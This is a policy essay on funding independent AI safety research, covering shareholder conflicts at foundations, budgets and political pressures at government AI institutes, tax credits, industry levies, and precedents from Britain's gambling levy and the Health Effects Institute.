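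Most of this money would go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But even 5% for AI safety would be $1.85 billion a year, as much as all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* doubts that non-profits can absorb so much so quickly, and asks what it means for democracy when a few people with technology fortunes set the agenda. Berger, by contrast, thinks donors should support causes with a strong ethical case that voters and markets neglect, and AI safety looked like such a cause a decade ago.

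Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of frontier AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the budget for this work would rise and fall with the share prices of the companies it examines.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, all of it in one AI company's shares, and each year spends 10% of its assets, currently $1 billion, on studying AI companies. If the shares halve, the next budget falls to $500 million and some researchers lose their jobs. If the shares double, the budget rises to $2 billion, but the foundation now has twice as much to lose from bad news about the company.

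That potential loss can be far larger than the cost of the research. A $5 million study that reveals a serious flaw, and lowers the share price by 1%, costs the original $10 billion foundation another $100 million. Its trustees might publish the study anyway, and they should. They would still have a conflict of interest similar to that of the company's own managers. Selling shares reduces both problems:

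| Part of the $10 billion held in the company's shares | Annual budget after the shares halve | Loss if a study lowers the share price by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $750 million | $50 million |
| 10% | $950 million | $10 million |
| None | $1 billion | None |

The table is based on the foundation's other investments holding their value. Those investments would probably fall too in a general collapse of AI stocks, so selling one company's shares protects the budget less than the table shows.

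The effects of a fall in AI companies' share prices also depend on its cause. If investors lose faith in the whole industry, AI companies will find it harder to pay for new models, so there may be fewer new dangers to study. If shares fall because a model has caused a disaster, the budget for safety research would shrink when governments and the public most need the results.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a leading donor to AI safety and other causes favored by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, many researchers lost money they had been promised. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) reports that the movement is still reckoning with that failure. A grantee who has hired ten people would face the same problem if money tied to Anthropic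 stopped, even though Anthropic's business is not a fraud like Bankman-Fried's.

A foundation that keeps its shares can limit budget cuts after a price fall by basing its budget on the average value of its assets over three years. In the example, the first budget after the shares halved would then be $833 million instead of $500 million. Multi-year grants paid in advance protect individual projects even better. Neither measure reduces the conflict of interest, because the foundation still owns the shares.

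### What funders do to stay independent

Coefficient Giving has addressed part of its conflict of interest by giving shares away. It sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to advance its charitable aims, and it now immediately donates any resulting equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Its AI policy grants therefore can't raise the value of its own shares in those companies. The malaria charity bears the risk that AI stocks will fall, but it doesn't fund research on AI companies.

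This rule covers Coefficient Giving's own investments from now on. It doesn't require an Anthropic founder to sell shares before donating through Coefficient, so the founder could still lose billions if a study Coefficient funded hurt the company. Coefficient also forbids its team members to trade on confidential information or in companies on a restricted list. Those bans stop employees from profiting by trading around a grant, but they don't by themselves make anyone give up shares they already own.

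The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. An outside investor with a large holding in Anthropic could apparently still donate. Astralis pools donations from more than a dozen people, and no single donor dominates. Even with these restrictions, it aimed to mobilise about $100 million in 2026, according to Manifund. It would forgo more money if AI employees started giving billions.

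Excluding every donor with AI shares would be stricter, but it would cost the field a lot of money and might shut out Tallinn, who funds some of the companies' toughest critics. A better rule would let such donors give but keep them out of decisions about companies in which they hold shares. They could sell their shares before funding an evaluator, or hand over the money for several years and let a panel without AI holdings choose the projects. They could also publish the size of their stakes, so that readers of a favorable report on Anthropic could see whether its funders own 0.01% of the company or 5%.

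## Research paid for by governments

A government can pay for safety research without owning shares in AI companies or relying on a few wealthy donors. It can also publish the results and use them to write laws. But politicians control the funding, so a new minister can redirect or close a programme that took years to build.

### How public money reaches researchers

In the United States, Congress votes on funding for AI safety research every year as a tiny part of a very large bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for a group of agencies that includes NASA and the Justice Department. The president asked for $27 million for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation center, or about 0.03% of that total.

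Once a legislature has approved the money, a government can spend it in its own institute, through a research council, or through an agency that funds a few ambitious programmes.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, who test AI models and study how to control them. It also gives grants, including those of the Alignment Project. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October, without specifying over how many years. If that money were spread evenly over three years, AISI's yearly budget would rise to £106 million.

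A state institute can turn to an urgent problem within days, and its staff get better with each model they test. But AISI is part of a government department, so ministers can change its priorities, and its managers may hesitate to embarrass them.

The American equivalent, CAISI, is much smaller. The Trump administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The think tank IFP puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

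At a research council, academics score other researchers' proposals, and the council funds as many of the top-rated ones as its budget allows. British law protects this process through the Haldane principle, under which ministers set the overall budget but leave decisions on individual proposals to expert review. Peer review makes it hard for a minister to pick a favorite project, but reviewers can prefer familiar methods. Peer review can also reinforce industrial selection, as it did in Holman and Bruner's model.

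It is hard to find out how much research councils spend on AI safety. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, but that covers everything from healthcare to computing. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million for the first projects in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, its dedicated safety programme. Open Philanthropy contributed to that programme, so the money was not all public.

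Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, gives a programme director a budget and a goal. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme pays mathematicians to develop precise languages for describing a system and its safety conditions, so that a computer can check a proof that the system meets them. The teams include independent researchers with no university post, who often struggle to win ordinary grants.

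A programme director can back an idea that a committee would consider too strange, and can change course quickly, but the programme then depends on a few people's judgement. ARIA lists several of the theory projects as closed, perhaps because they finished, and its open call is for cybersecurity. The programme now aims to have AI agents check critical infrastructure and other systems. Its emphasis appears to have moved away from proving that AI systems themselves are safe, the work that companies are least likely to fund.

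The European Commission's AI Office is mainly a regulator. It had more than 125 staff in 2025 and offered contractors about €9 million that year to help it test for risks such as manipulation and loss of control. Commission officials chose the topics because they needed the tests to enforce the AI Act.

| Public body | Funding | Who chooses the research | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, before the extra £120 million | Its managers, within a government department | Model tests, testing software, advice to ministers |
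| US CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | $10 million a year | Its managers, within the Commerce Department | Model tests and voluntary guidelines |
| US National Science Foundation | $10.9 million for its first safety projects (2023) | Academic reviewers | University research |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million in total | A programme director | Mathematical methods and software |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million for outside technical work (2025) | Commission officials | Tests that support enforcement |

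The table mixes yearly budgets with one-off sums, so it can't be used to rank its five entries. The amounts are small compared with the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving alone expects to give in 2026 to reduce catastrophic risks.

### Why taxpayers might pay

A government has more reason than a company to fund research that helps everyone, because it answers to many of the people who benefit. But a safety method that a British institute publishes also protects people in Brazil, so governments can free-ride on one another just as companies do.

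Suppose, as in the earlier model, that the world should spend $10 billion a year on safety research, and that each country's share of the benefit matches its share of the world economy. The United States would receive about a quarter of the benefit and Britain about 3%. If each government considered only its own citizens, the US would spend $2.5 billion and Britain would add nothing, because it would want the world total to be only $300 million.

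The British institute has a larger budget than its American counterpart, so free-riding doesn't explain why the American budget is so small. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on its center if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does. That estimate looks too high. British public spending is about £1.3 trillion and US federal spending is about $7 trillion, so the American equivalent of the British institute's £66 million would be closer to $350 million, which is still 35 times what Congress provides.

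Public money also lets a government hear bad news from people who don't work for AI companies. On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that, on the current course, AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they described this conclusion as highly uncertain. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

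Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. He then set out four principles for AI, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). One was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks, possibly from inside the companies. He also credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative predecessor, with founding the institute.

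The letter is limited evidence of AISI's independence because it supported a change Burnham was already making. He had decided to put AI at the top of his G20 agenda and had taken advice from several sources before he spoke. A finding that damaged one of his own policies would be a better test. But the letter does show that a state institute can warn publicly that its country's preferred technology may become uncontrollable, and that its scientists can reach a head of government within a day.

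Governments also need their own experts to regulate. IFP reports that the White House hurriedly set up a task force after Anthropic and OpenAI released models in spring 2026 that were much better at carrying out cyberattacks. Weeks later, the agency that protects America's critical infrastructure still didn't have access to Anthropic's model. Officials who had already tested such models could have told political leaders what the new ones could do. Without such officials, a government has to ask the companies, or pay consultants who may also work for the companies.

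### Slow budgets and low pay

Planning for a public budget starts long before the money can be spent. CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sends its budget request to the Commerce Department. The department sends its own request to the White House, and the president then sends a budget to Congress. Gates and Szakal (2026) described these steps in *NIST Budget Update* in June 2026, when the agency was already working on the budget for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027. If NIST found in December 2026 that it needed a new $5 million testing programme, it would normally have missed the main round of requests for 2028 and might have to wait until October 2028 for the money.

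Congress can also take a long time to write an institution into law. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would do this for CAISI and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money separately. Khan notes that the draft Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year, ten times the present amount.

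Slow procedure does not excuse the whole shortfall, though. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's own AI plan assigns it. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible. Raising the center's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money and would not require a new law. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration could have provided more itself, but other NIST laboratories would have received less.

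Pay is a harder problem. IFP assumes a typical technical salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 per employee including benefits and overheads. At that cost, $10 million would employ about 28 people, with nothing left for computing power. Anthropic can also offer its employees shares. Khan warns that special hiring rules, such as those Congress gave the US semiconductor programme, help an agency recruit quickly but don't close the pay gap.

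Some experts take government jobs despite the lower pay. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience helps AISI understand the companies, but public researchers who might want to go back have a conflict of interest. Khan considers this revolving door almost unavoidable in such a small field and recommends recusal and a waiting period before people move between government and industry. A long waiting period would make the public job even less attractive, so governments would probably have to pay more to impose one.

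Another bill before Congress, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work, including fellowships. This would help with recruitment, but it would also make an agency that tests AI models partly dependent on the companies that sell them.

### Access by consent

CAISSI, like AISI, needs companies' consent to test their unreleased models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center will "establish voluntary agreements" with developers and serve as their main point of contact in government. Both therefore have some of the same reasons as METR to avoid angering a company.

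Public research can depend on companies in other ways. In October the British government announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice the public contribution at face value. The lab will mostly use AI to study pathogens, so its findings may never reflect badly on either company. But if it designs its methods around their models and the credits run out after a few years, the government will have to pay for the models or rebuild those methods without them.

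The European Commission can legally demand access from companies, so it does not depend on their goodwill. But it needs enough skilled staff to know what to ask for, and a company can comply with a demand while volunteering nothing. Voluntary cooperation may give researchers a fuller picture while it lasts, since employees can talk without worrying that their answers will become evidence against the company.

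### When a new government changes the mandate

Both leading state institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute was first, becoming the AI Security Institute in February and gaining a team to study criminal misuse. In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian saw this as a move away from reliable and ethical AI and towards crime and security threats. The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

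The US followed in June, when the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. The US Department of Commerce called the new center "pro-innovation, pro-science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The center was renamed CAISSI in 2026 because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

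Britain's AISI still lists alignment, the control of misaligned systems and AI's influence on people's views among its research areas, and its budget has grown since its change of name. It has now served prime ministers from both main parties. CAISI has an official mandate to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That could discourage work on loss of control, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens.

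The American center has changed leaders as well as names. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more influence and money, which could happen even if findings are softened.

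Officials have also restricted what the center publishes. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the center to stop releasing its assessments of leading models. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The center did not stop publishing altogether, though. NIST lists a later assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that Z.ai, a Chinese competitor, released on 16 June.

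Some of this secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how well a model finds software flaws could help attackers. But it could affect the public record much as the unpublished drug trials in Oostrom's study did. If an agency tests ten American and ten Chinese models, finds serious weaknesses in half of each group, and publishes only the Chinese results, readers will learn of five Chinese models with serious weaknesses and no American ones.

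Peer review doesn't protect research from political change. In April 2025 the NSF cancelled hundreds of grants that expert reviewers had approved, including many for research on misinformation. Some researchers had already hired staff for these projects. The NSF said it would no longer support efforts to combat misinformation if those efforts could be used to infringe Americans' right to free speech. Supporters of the decision believed that such research had helped officials and platforms suppress lawful opinions. A federal judge later ordered the government to restore some grants to University of California researchers, but students who lose their salaries can't wait long for a court ruling.

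MeriTalk reports that the administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut $707 million from the federal cybersecurity agency, which the administration also accused of focusing more on censorship than on protecting critical systems. Lutnick mentioned censorship too in his statement about the AI Safety Institute. If studying how chatbots persuade voters starts to look partisan, researchers in that field could lose their grants just as misinformation researchers did. Research on biological weapons is at less risk of losing funding because neither party wants to defend those weapons.

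Governments can also cut research funding for reasons unrelated to AI. Kratsios said in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, although the government was pledging $5 billion to increase the use of AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A safety researcher may therefore lose a grant in the same year that the government spends more on AI.

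### The state's own stake in AI

Governments want AI to succeed too. NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness, according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026). CAISI must also help guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure that the US dominates international standards. If its scientists found that a European safety rule worked well, publishing the result would undermine that part of their job.

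Britain has a similar conflict on a smaller scale. When AISI launched a £5 million fund for outside research in March 2025, the government said in a press release that the work would increase public confidence in AI, leading more people to use it and boosting growth. The October package that gave AISI its extra £120 million also put another £60 million into a state fund that invests directly in British AI companies. If one of those companies builds a frontier model, AISI will be testing a model from a company the government partly owns.

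This interest is weaker than a company's. An American official doesn't lose a bonus when a study lowers OpenAI's share price, and governments also have to deal with the cyberattacks and unemployment that AI might cause. Accurate tests can also help the industry grow, since hospitals and banks are more likely to buy systems they can trust. Problems arise when a minister needs good news about AI quickly. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. Its scientists may find evidence for rules that ministers have been reluctant to write.

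### China

China probably pays for much of its AI safety research with public money, but nobody seems to have published a reliable total. The consultancy Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. These figures, reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), measure published research, not money or jobs.

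The two monthly counts suggest growth of almost 60%, but conference deadlines can make one month much busier than another. The counts also don't show who chose the topics. A state laboratory could have planned the 57 papers, or university researchers could have proposed them independently.

Chinese researchers have few alternatives to the state and companies. The writer Nick Corvino described independent safety groups as having "basically no money". Charities gave scientific research 14.6 billion yuan in 2023, about a tenth of the donations in one national survey, but the survey has no separate figure for AI safety. Foreign donors must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account. A Chinese researcher who loses state support may therefore have no other funder to ask, while an American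 misinformation researcher who loses a federal grant can at least apply to a foundation.

### Should the regulator choose the research?

American car safety shows why a regulator might want to do its own research. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. Its engineers can study what they need to know for the next rule, and buyers can use the results to compare cars. AI regulators could work similarly.

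People know what a crash test should measure, but AI regulators would often have to invent a test, require companies to pass it, and then pay for research on whether it works. Suppose a regulator requires every developer to test its models for dangerous hacking skills, and a university asks for $500,000 to find out how many dangerous models pass. If the regulator also awards the grants, its officials must decide whether to fund a study that could show their own rule has failed. They may fund it anyway, but a separate research council would have less reason to refuse.

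OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI evaluate models, develop standards, certify private assessors and give grants to organisations that want to become assessors. Khan thinks the grants are probably necessary, because there are so few independent evaluators, but warns that they could quietly favor industry-friendly methods. An evaluator who wanted both a grant and a certificate from CAISI would have good reason to use the methods its officials liked.

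Khan also worries about the companies' influence on the center's methods. If they help design a test and CAISI issues it under its own name, the public may mistake the industry's preference for a government judgement. That could be worse than relying on a weaker agency whose limits everybody understands. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and leaving the final wording to CAISI.

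The US dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it until Congress split it up in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and another agency took over most energy research and development. But Congress gave the regulator its own research office so that it could check the industry's safety claims without relying on the promoters.

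A similar split would suit AI. A regulator needs a budget for tests that bear directly on its decisions, such as whether a safeguard still works after an update. Academic reviewers might reject them as too routine. A separate council that awards grants by peer review should fund longer-term research, including studies of whether the regulator's methods work well. The two bodies could share data, but officials who enforce the rules shouldn't vote on the grants.

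The Federation of American Scientists has proposed another kind of arm's-length body in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It would accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer had to choose who tested their products. This would remove a conflict of interest, but an evaluator that fell out with the clearinghouse might lose both its accreditation and its income. Having separate panels decide on accreditation and funding, with a right of appeal, would reduce that risk.

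A funder that is separate from the regulator can still face political interference. The NSF regulates no AI companies, and its grants for misinformation research were still cancelled. An arm's-length funder would need directors whom a president couldn't fire for an unwelcome finding, a legal right to publish without a minister's approval, and grants paid several years in advance. Even then, a legislature could refuse to renew its budget unless the law gave the funder income that didn't depend on a yearly vote.

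## Spending rules, tax credits, levies and pooled funds

A levy on AI companies could give a public research funder an income that doesn't depend on a yearly vote. Legislators could also require companies to spend a minimum amount on safety research, or offer a tax credit that makes the research cheaper. Companies could set up a common fund without a law. Any of these could bring in more money, but only the levy and the common fund take the choice of projects away from the company that pays.

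| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who chooses the projects | Needs legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending rule | The legislature | The company | Yes |
| Tax credit | The company | The company, within areas that the tax authority accepts | Yes |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The companies that join | An independent manager | No |
| Statutory levy | The legislature or ministers | A research council or similar body | Yes |

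### A third of the research budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This is still only a recommendation, and Anthropic reported using 6% of its research computing power for safety, far below a third.

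A binding version would require a company to spend $1 on safety for every $2 it spent on other AI research, so a $2 billion capability project would cost $3 billion in total. Some projects would no longer be worth starting, so the rule would slow companies down a little as well as increase safety funding.

It would also reward creative accounting. Take a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI research, including $600 million on safety. It could reach a third in several ways:

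| What the company does | Reported safety research | Reported total | Extra safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds safety research and cuts nothing | $4.7 billion | $14.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Moves money from other research | $3.33 billion | $10 billion | $2.73 billion |
| Relabels existing work as safety research | $3.33 billion | $10 billion | None |
| Relabels most other research as product engineering | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion | None |

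A company can relabel spending as safety research at almost no cost, and it may not even have to lie. It could plausibly count its whole budget for reinforcement learning from human feedback, because that technique makes models both safer and more useful.

Dean and Larsen's strict audit rule would prevent most of this by excluding any work with a capability benefit. Companies already have a commercial reason to pay for safety work that improves the product, so excluding it is less unfair than it may seem. The law would also have to define the total, for example as everything the company spends on technical staff and computing power for AI development. Even then, the company's managers would choose the projects and decide what to publish. A legislature that wanted independent research would have to require some of the money to leave the company.

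### A 25% tax credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress use a budget bill to let frontier developers claim a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel argues that this research helps the public without necessarily earning the developer anything, and that a credit would narrow the gap between the public benefit and the developer's return. Haykel cites GPT-4o as one example of commercial pressure. OpenAI reportedly rushed the model's safety evaluations before launching it in 2024, and an internal analysis after the launch found that it exceeded OpenAI's own standards for harmful persuasion.

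To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on qualifying research than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions for security), and maintain a public framework stating what it would do if a model crossed certain danger thresholds. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would enforce these conditions and could consult agencies such as NIST. Eight research areas would qualify, including alignment, protection against attackers, fairness and "human-AI collaboration", which could cover a lot of ordinary product design.

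Haykel's worked example leaves the size of the subsidy unclear. An imaginary developer called Matrix earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A 25% tax credit would normally take $10 million off Matrix's tax bill, but Haykel describes the $10 million as income that becomes exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that exemption would save Matrix only $2.1 million, about 5% of its spending on the research.

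The economic model of underinvestment shows how much this wording matters. In that model a company captures a share s of the benefit of safety research and spends s·a. A credit at rate c lowers the company's cost for each dollar of research to 1 − c. The company spends until its return on another dollar, s·a/x, falls to that cost, so its spending rises to s·a/(1 − c). If s is 10% and a is $10 billion, the results are:

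| Subsidy | Company's cost per dollar of research | Research it funds | Cost to the Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $1 billion | None |
| 25% of spending exempt from a 21% tax | $0.95 | $1.06 billion | $55 million |
| True 25% credit | $0.75 | $1.33 billion | $333 million |
| 90% credit | $0.10 | $10 billion | $9 billion |

A true 25% credit would fund $333 million of extra research for the same amount in lost tax, and in the model that research is worth about $2.9 billion to society. But the credit only adds a third to what a company would have spent anyway. If s is zero, as it may be for a study that could only embarrass the company, the credit produces no extra research.

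The requirement to spend more each year is supposed to stop the government from paying for research that companies already do, but it also rewards trivial increases. If Matrix spent $40 million in both 2027 and 2028, it would get no credit for 2028. If it spent one dollar more in 2028, and the credit covered all its qualifying research as in Haykel's example, it would save $10 million. Its managers would have a good reason to raise the budget in tiny steps, or to relabel a little more product work as qualifying research each year. The publication rule would at least give outsiders a chance to notice the relabelling.

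Some of the most important developers couldn't use an ordinary tax credit. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or transferable for developers that operate at a loss, so they could receive it as cash or sell it. The Treasury would then be paying companies that had just raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, which might be hard to defend in Congress.

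### A voluntary pool

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie argued in Tech Policy Press that AI companies should create something like the association that grew into the first TÜV, and do so before their first disaster. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded that association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. TÜVs now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

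Each company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into the proposed AI Assessment Fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so they would not lose a client by writing a harsh report. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period, and they would have a protected way to report interference. The money would pay for assessments of AI models, but a fund with the same structure could also give research grants.

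Koivula and Tlaie expected each company to contribute about $10 million to $50 million, because the leading companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. Spending has risen a great deal since. The table applies the same 0.05% to the planned spending for 2026 that *Fortune* reported in October, in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree".

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% |
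|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $110 million |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | $103 million |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | $73 million |
| Total | Up to $740 billion | $370 million |

The $370 million is an upper bound for these four companies because it counts spending on Amazon's warehouses and on servers for ordinary cloud services, while the proposal would count only spending on general-purpose AI. If a third of the total spending qualified, the fund would receive about $123 million a year, roughly 12 times what the AI Safety Fund has raised altogether.

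Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a levy because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and rent often counts as an operating cost. Anthropic might therefore owe the fund very little, while the companies that own the data centers it uses would pay instead. A levy on the cost of computing power used for AI development would be fairer, provided that the owner and the renter didn't both pay for the same chips.

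The bigger weakness is that companies can refuse to join. If Meta stayed out, it would save up to $73 million a year and could still use any testing methods the fund published. Members could also leave after a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, to bring the founding members together. They cited the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent management, but it was managed by the Meridian Institute, which had announced its own closure the month before their article appeared. A new pool would need to name a successor for its manager and collect contributions several years in advance.

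### Britain's gambling levy

Britain relied on voluntary money from the gambling industry for about two decades before it introduced a levy. The charity GambleAware (2026) reports that companies supported research and treatment through "voluntary, ad hoc donations", and that the Gambling Act 2005 set out no alternative. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, later made a yearly contribution a condition of every operator's licence, but it had no power to set the amount.

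The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) gave two main reasons for replacing this system: many operators did not pay their fair share, and people believed that the industry influenced where the money went. The government thought this had eroded trust in treatment services and damaged the quality of research. It didn't have to prove that the industry had biased anything, because the suspicion alone was harmful.

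The levy began in April 2025. Most operators pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is what they keep after paying out winnings. The rate is 1.1% for online operators, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, 0.2% for bingo halls and 0.1% for family arcades. According to the UK government, the rates reflect differences in operating costs and levels of harm. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the £90 million to £100 million ministers had expected.

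The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* allocates half of the money to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The research share of the first year's revenue was about £24 million, most of which goes to UKRI. The industry has no say over how the money is spent. A board of officials recommends the percentages, while UKRI and the other commissioning bodies choose what to fund, according to the UK government's *Gambling Levy Programme Board*.

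The Gambling Commission collects the levy, passes it on as ministers direct and also receives a small part of the research share. It therefore has some control over research into rules it enforces. This conflict of interest matters less because UKRI controls most of the research money.

By August 2026 UKRI was funding a national evidence centre, 19 research partnerships and about 30 rapid reviews of existing studies. Some of these look at personal characteristics, such as how people sleep. Others examine restrictions on gambling marketing, sponsorship in sport and the commercial causes of harm, topics a gambling company would have less reason to support. UKRI opened another £18 million competition, *Gambling harms research grants*, in September, with awards of up to £2 million. It is too early to know whether levy-funded researchers will reach different conclusions from their industry-funded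 predecessors.

### The old money's influence on the new fund

The levy's first research competition caused a row before a winner was chosen. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) reports that UKRI had asked applicants for the £10 million evidence centre to form partnerships with organisations outside universities, including "industry". Will Prochaska, who campaigns against gambling adverts, said the gambling industry could have written the research themes and the initial conflict of interest policy. He argued that the industry had always been comfortable with studies of what was wrong with individual gamblers, but much less so with studies of its own products and advertising.

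UKRI revised the details of the call seven times. It explained that "industry" meant commercial organisations in general, and that it would allow gambling companies to take part only when high-quality research required it. It also promised to fund work on both individual and structural causes of harm.

Some academics wanted a ban of at least three years on applications from anyone who had received money from GambleAware or similar bodies. John McAlaney, a psychologist who studies online gambling, replied that this would exclude nearly every established researcher in the field, because there had been so few other sources of grants. As in the earlier example of industrial selection, a new funder that judges applicants by their record will inherit some of the old funder's preferences, but it can't fund much research without the people who know the subject.

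An AI levy would face the same problem, since so many safety researchers have worked for frontier companies or used their free credits. It would make more sense to let these researchers apply but reserve part of the budget for newcomers and for methods that companies have not supported. Reviewers with recent company ties could stay out of decisions on the reserved money.

The change of system also disrupted services. Some charities had depended on the industry's voluntary payments, and Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026) reports that the government created a temporary fund for charities while it prepared a permanent arrangement. If companies responded to an AI levy by cancelling their grants a year before the levy money arrived, small research groups might close.

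### Car makers and the Six Cities study

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in the United States studies the health effects of air pollution with money from both a regulator and the industry it regulates. Car industry leaders and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set it up in 1980. In 2000 it typically got half its funds from the EPA and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* still describes this funding as "balanced". An independent board governs the institute, one committee of scientists oversees its research, and another reviews the results.

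Its best-known test came from a study in which Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. They found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1997 the EPA used this result, along with a larger study based on American Cancer Society data, to support new limits on fine particles in the air.

Critics demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* describes protesters in white lab coats with signs telling Harvard to release the data. The protesters were employed by Citizens for a Sound Economy, an industry-backed group.

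Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how it kept its sponsors at a distance:

1. HEI's board appointed a panel of experts to oversee the project.
2. The panel held a competition and selected a team led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa.
3. An advisory board of scientists and interested parties suggested questions for the team to investigate.
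4. The team examined the confidential data, audited a sample of the records and repeated the original analysis.
5. The team tried other statistical methods to see whether the result would change.
6. A separate panel reviewed the team's work.

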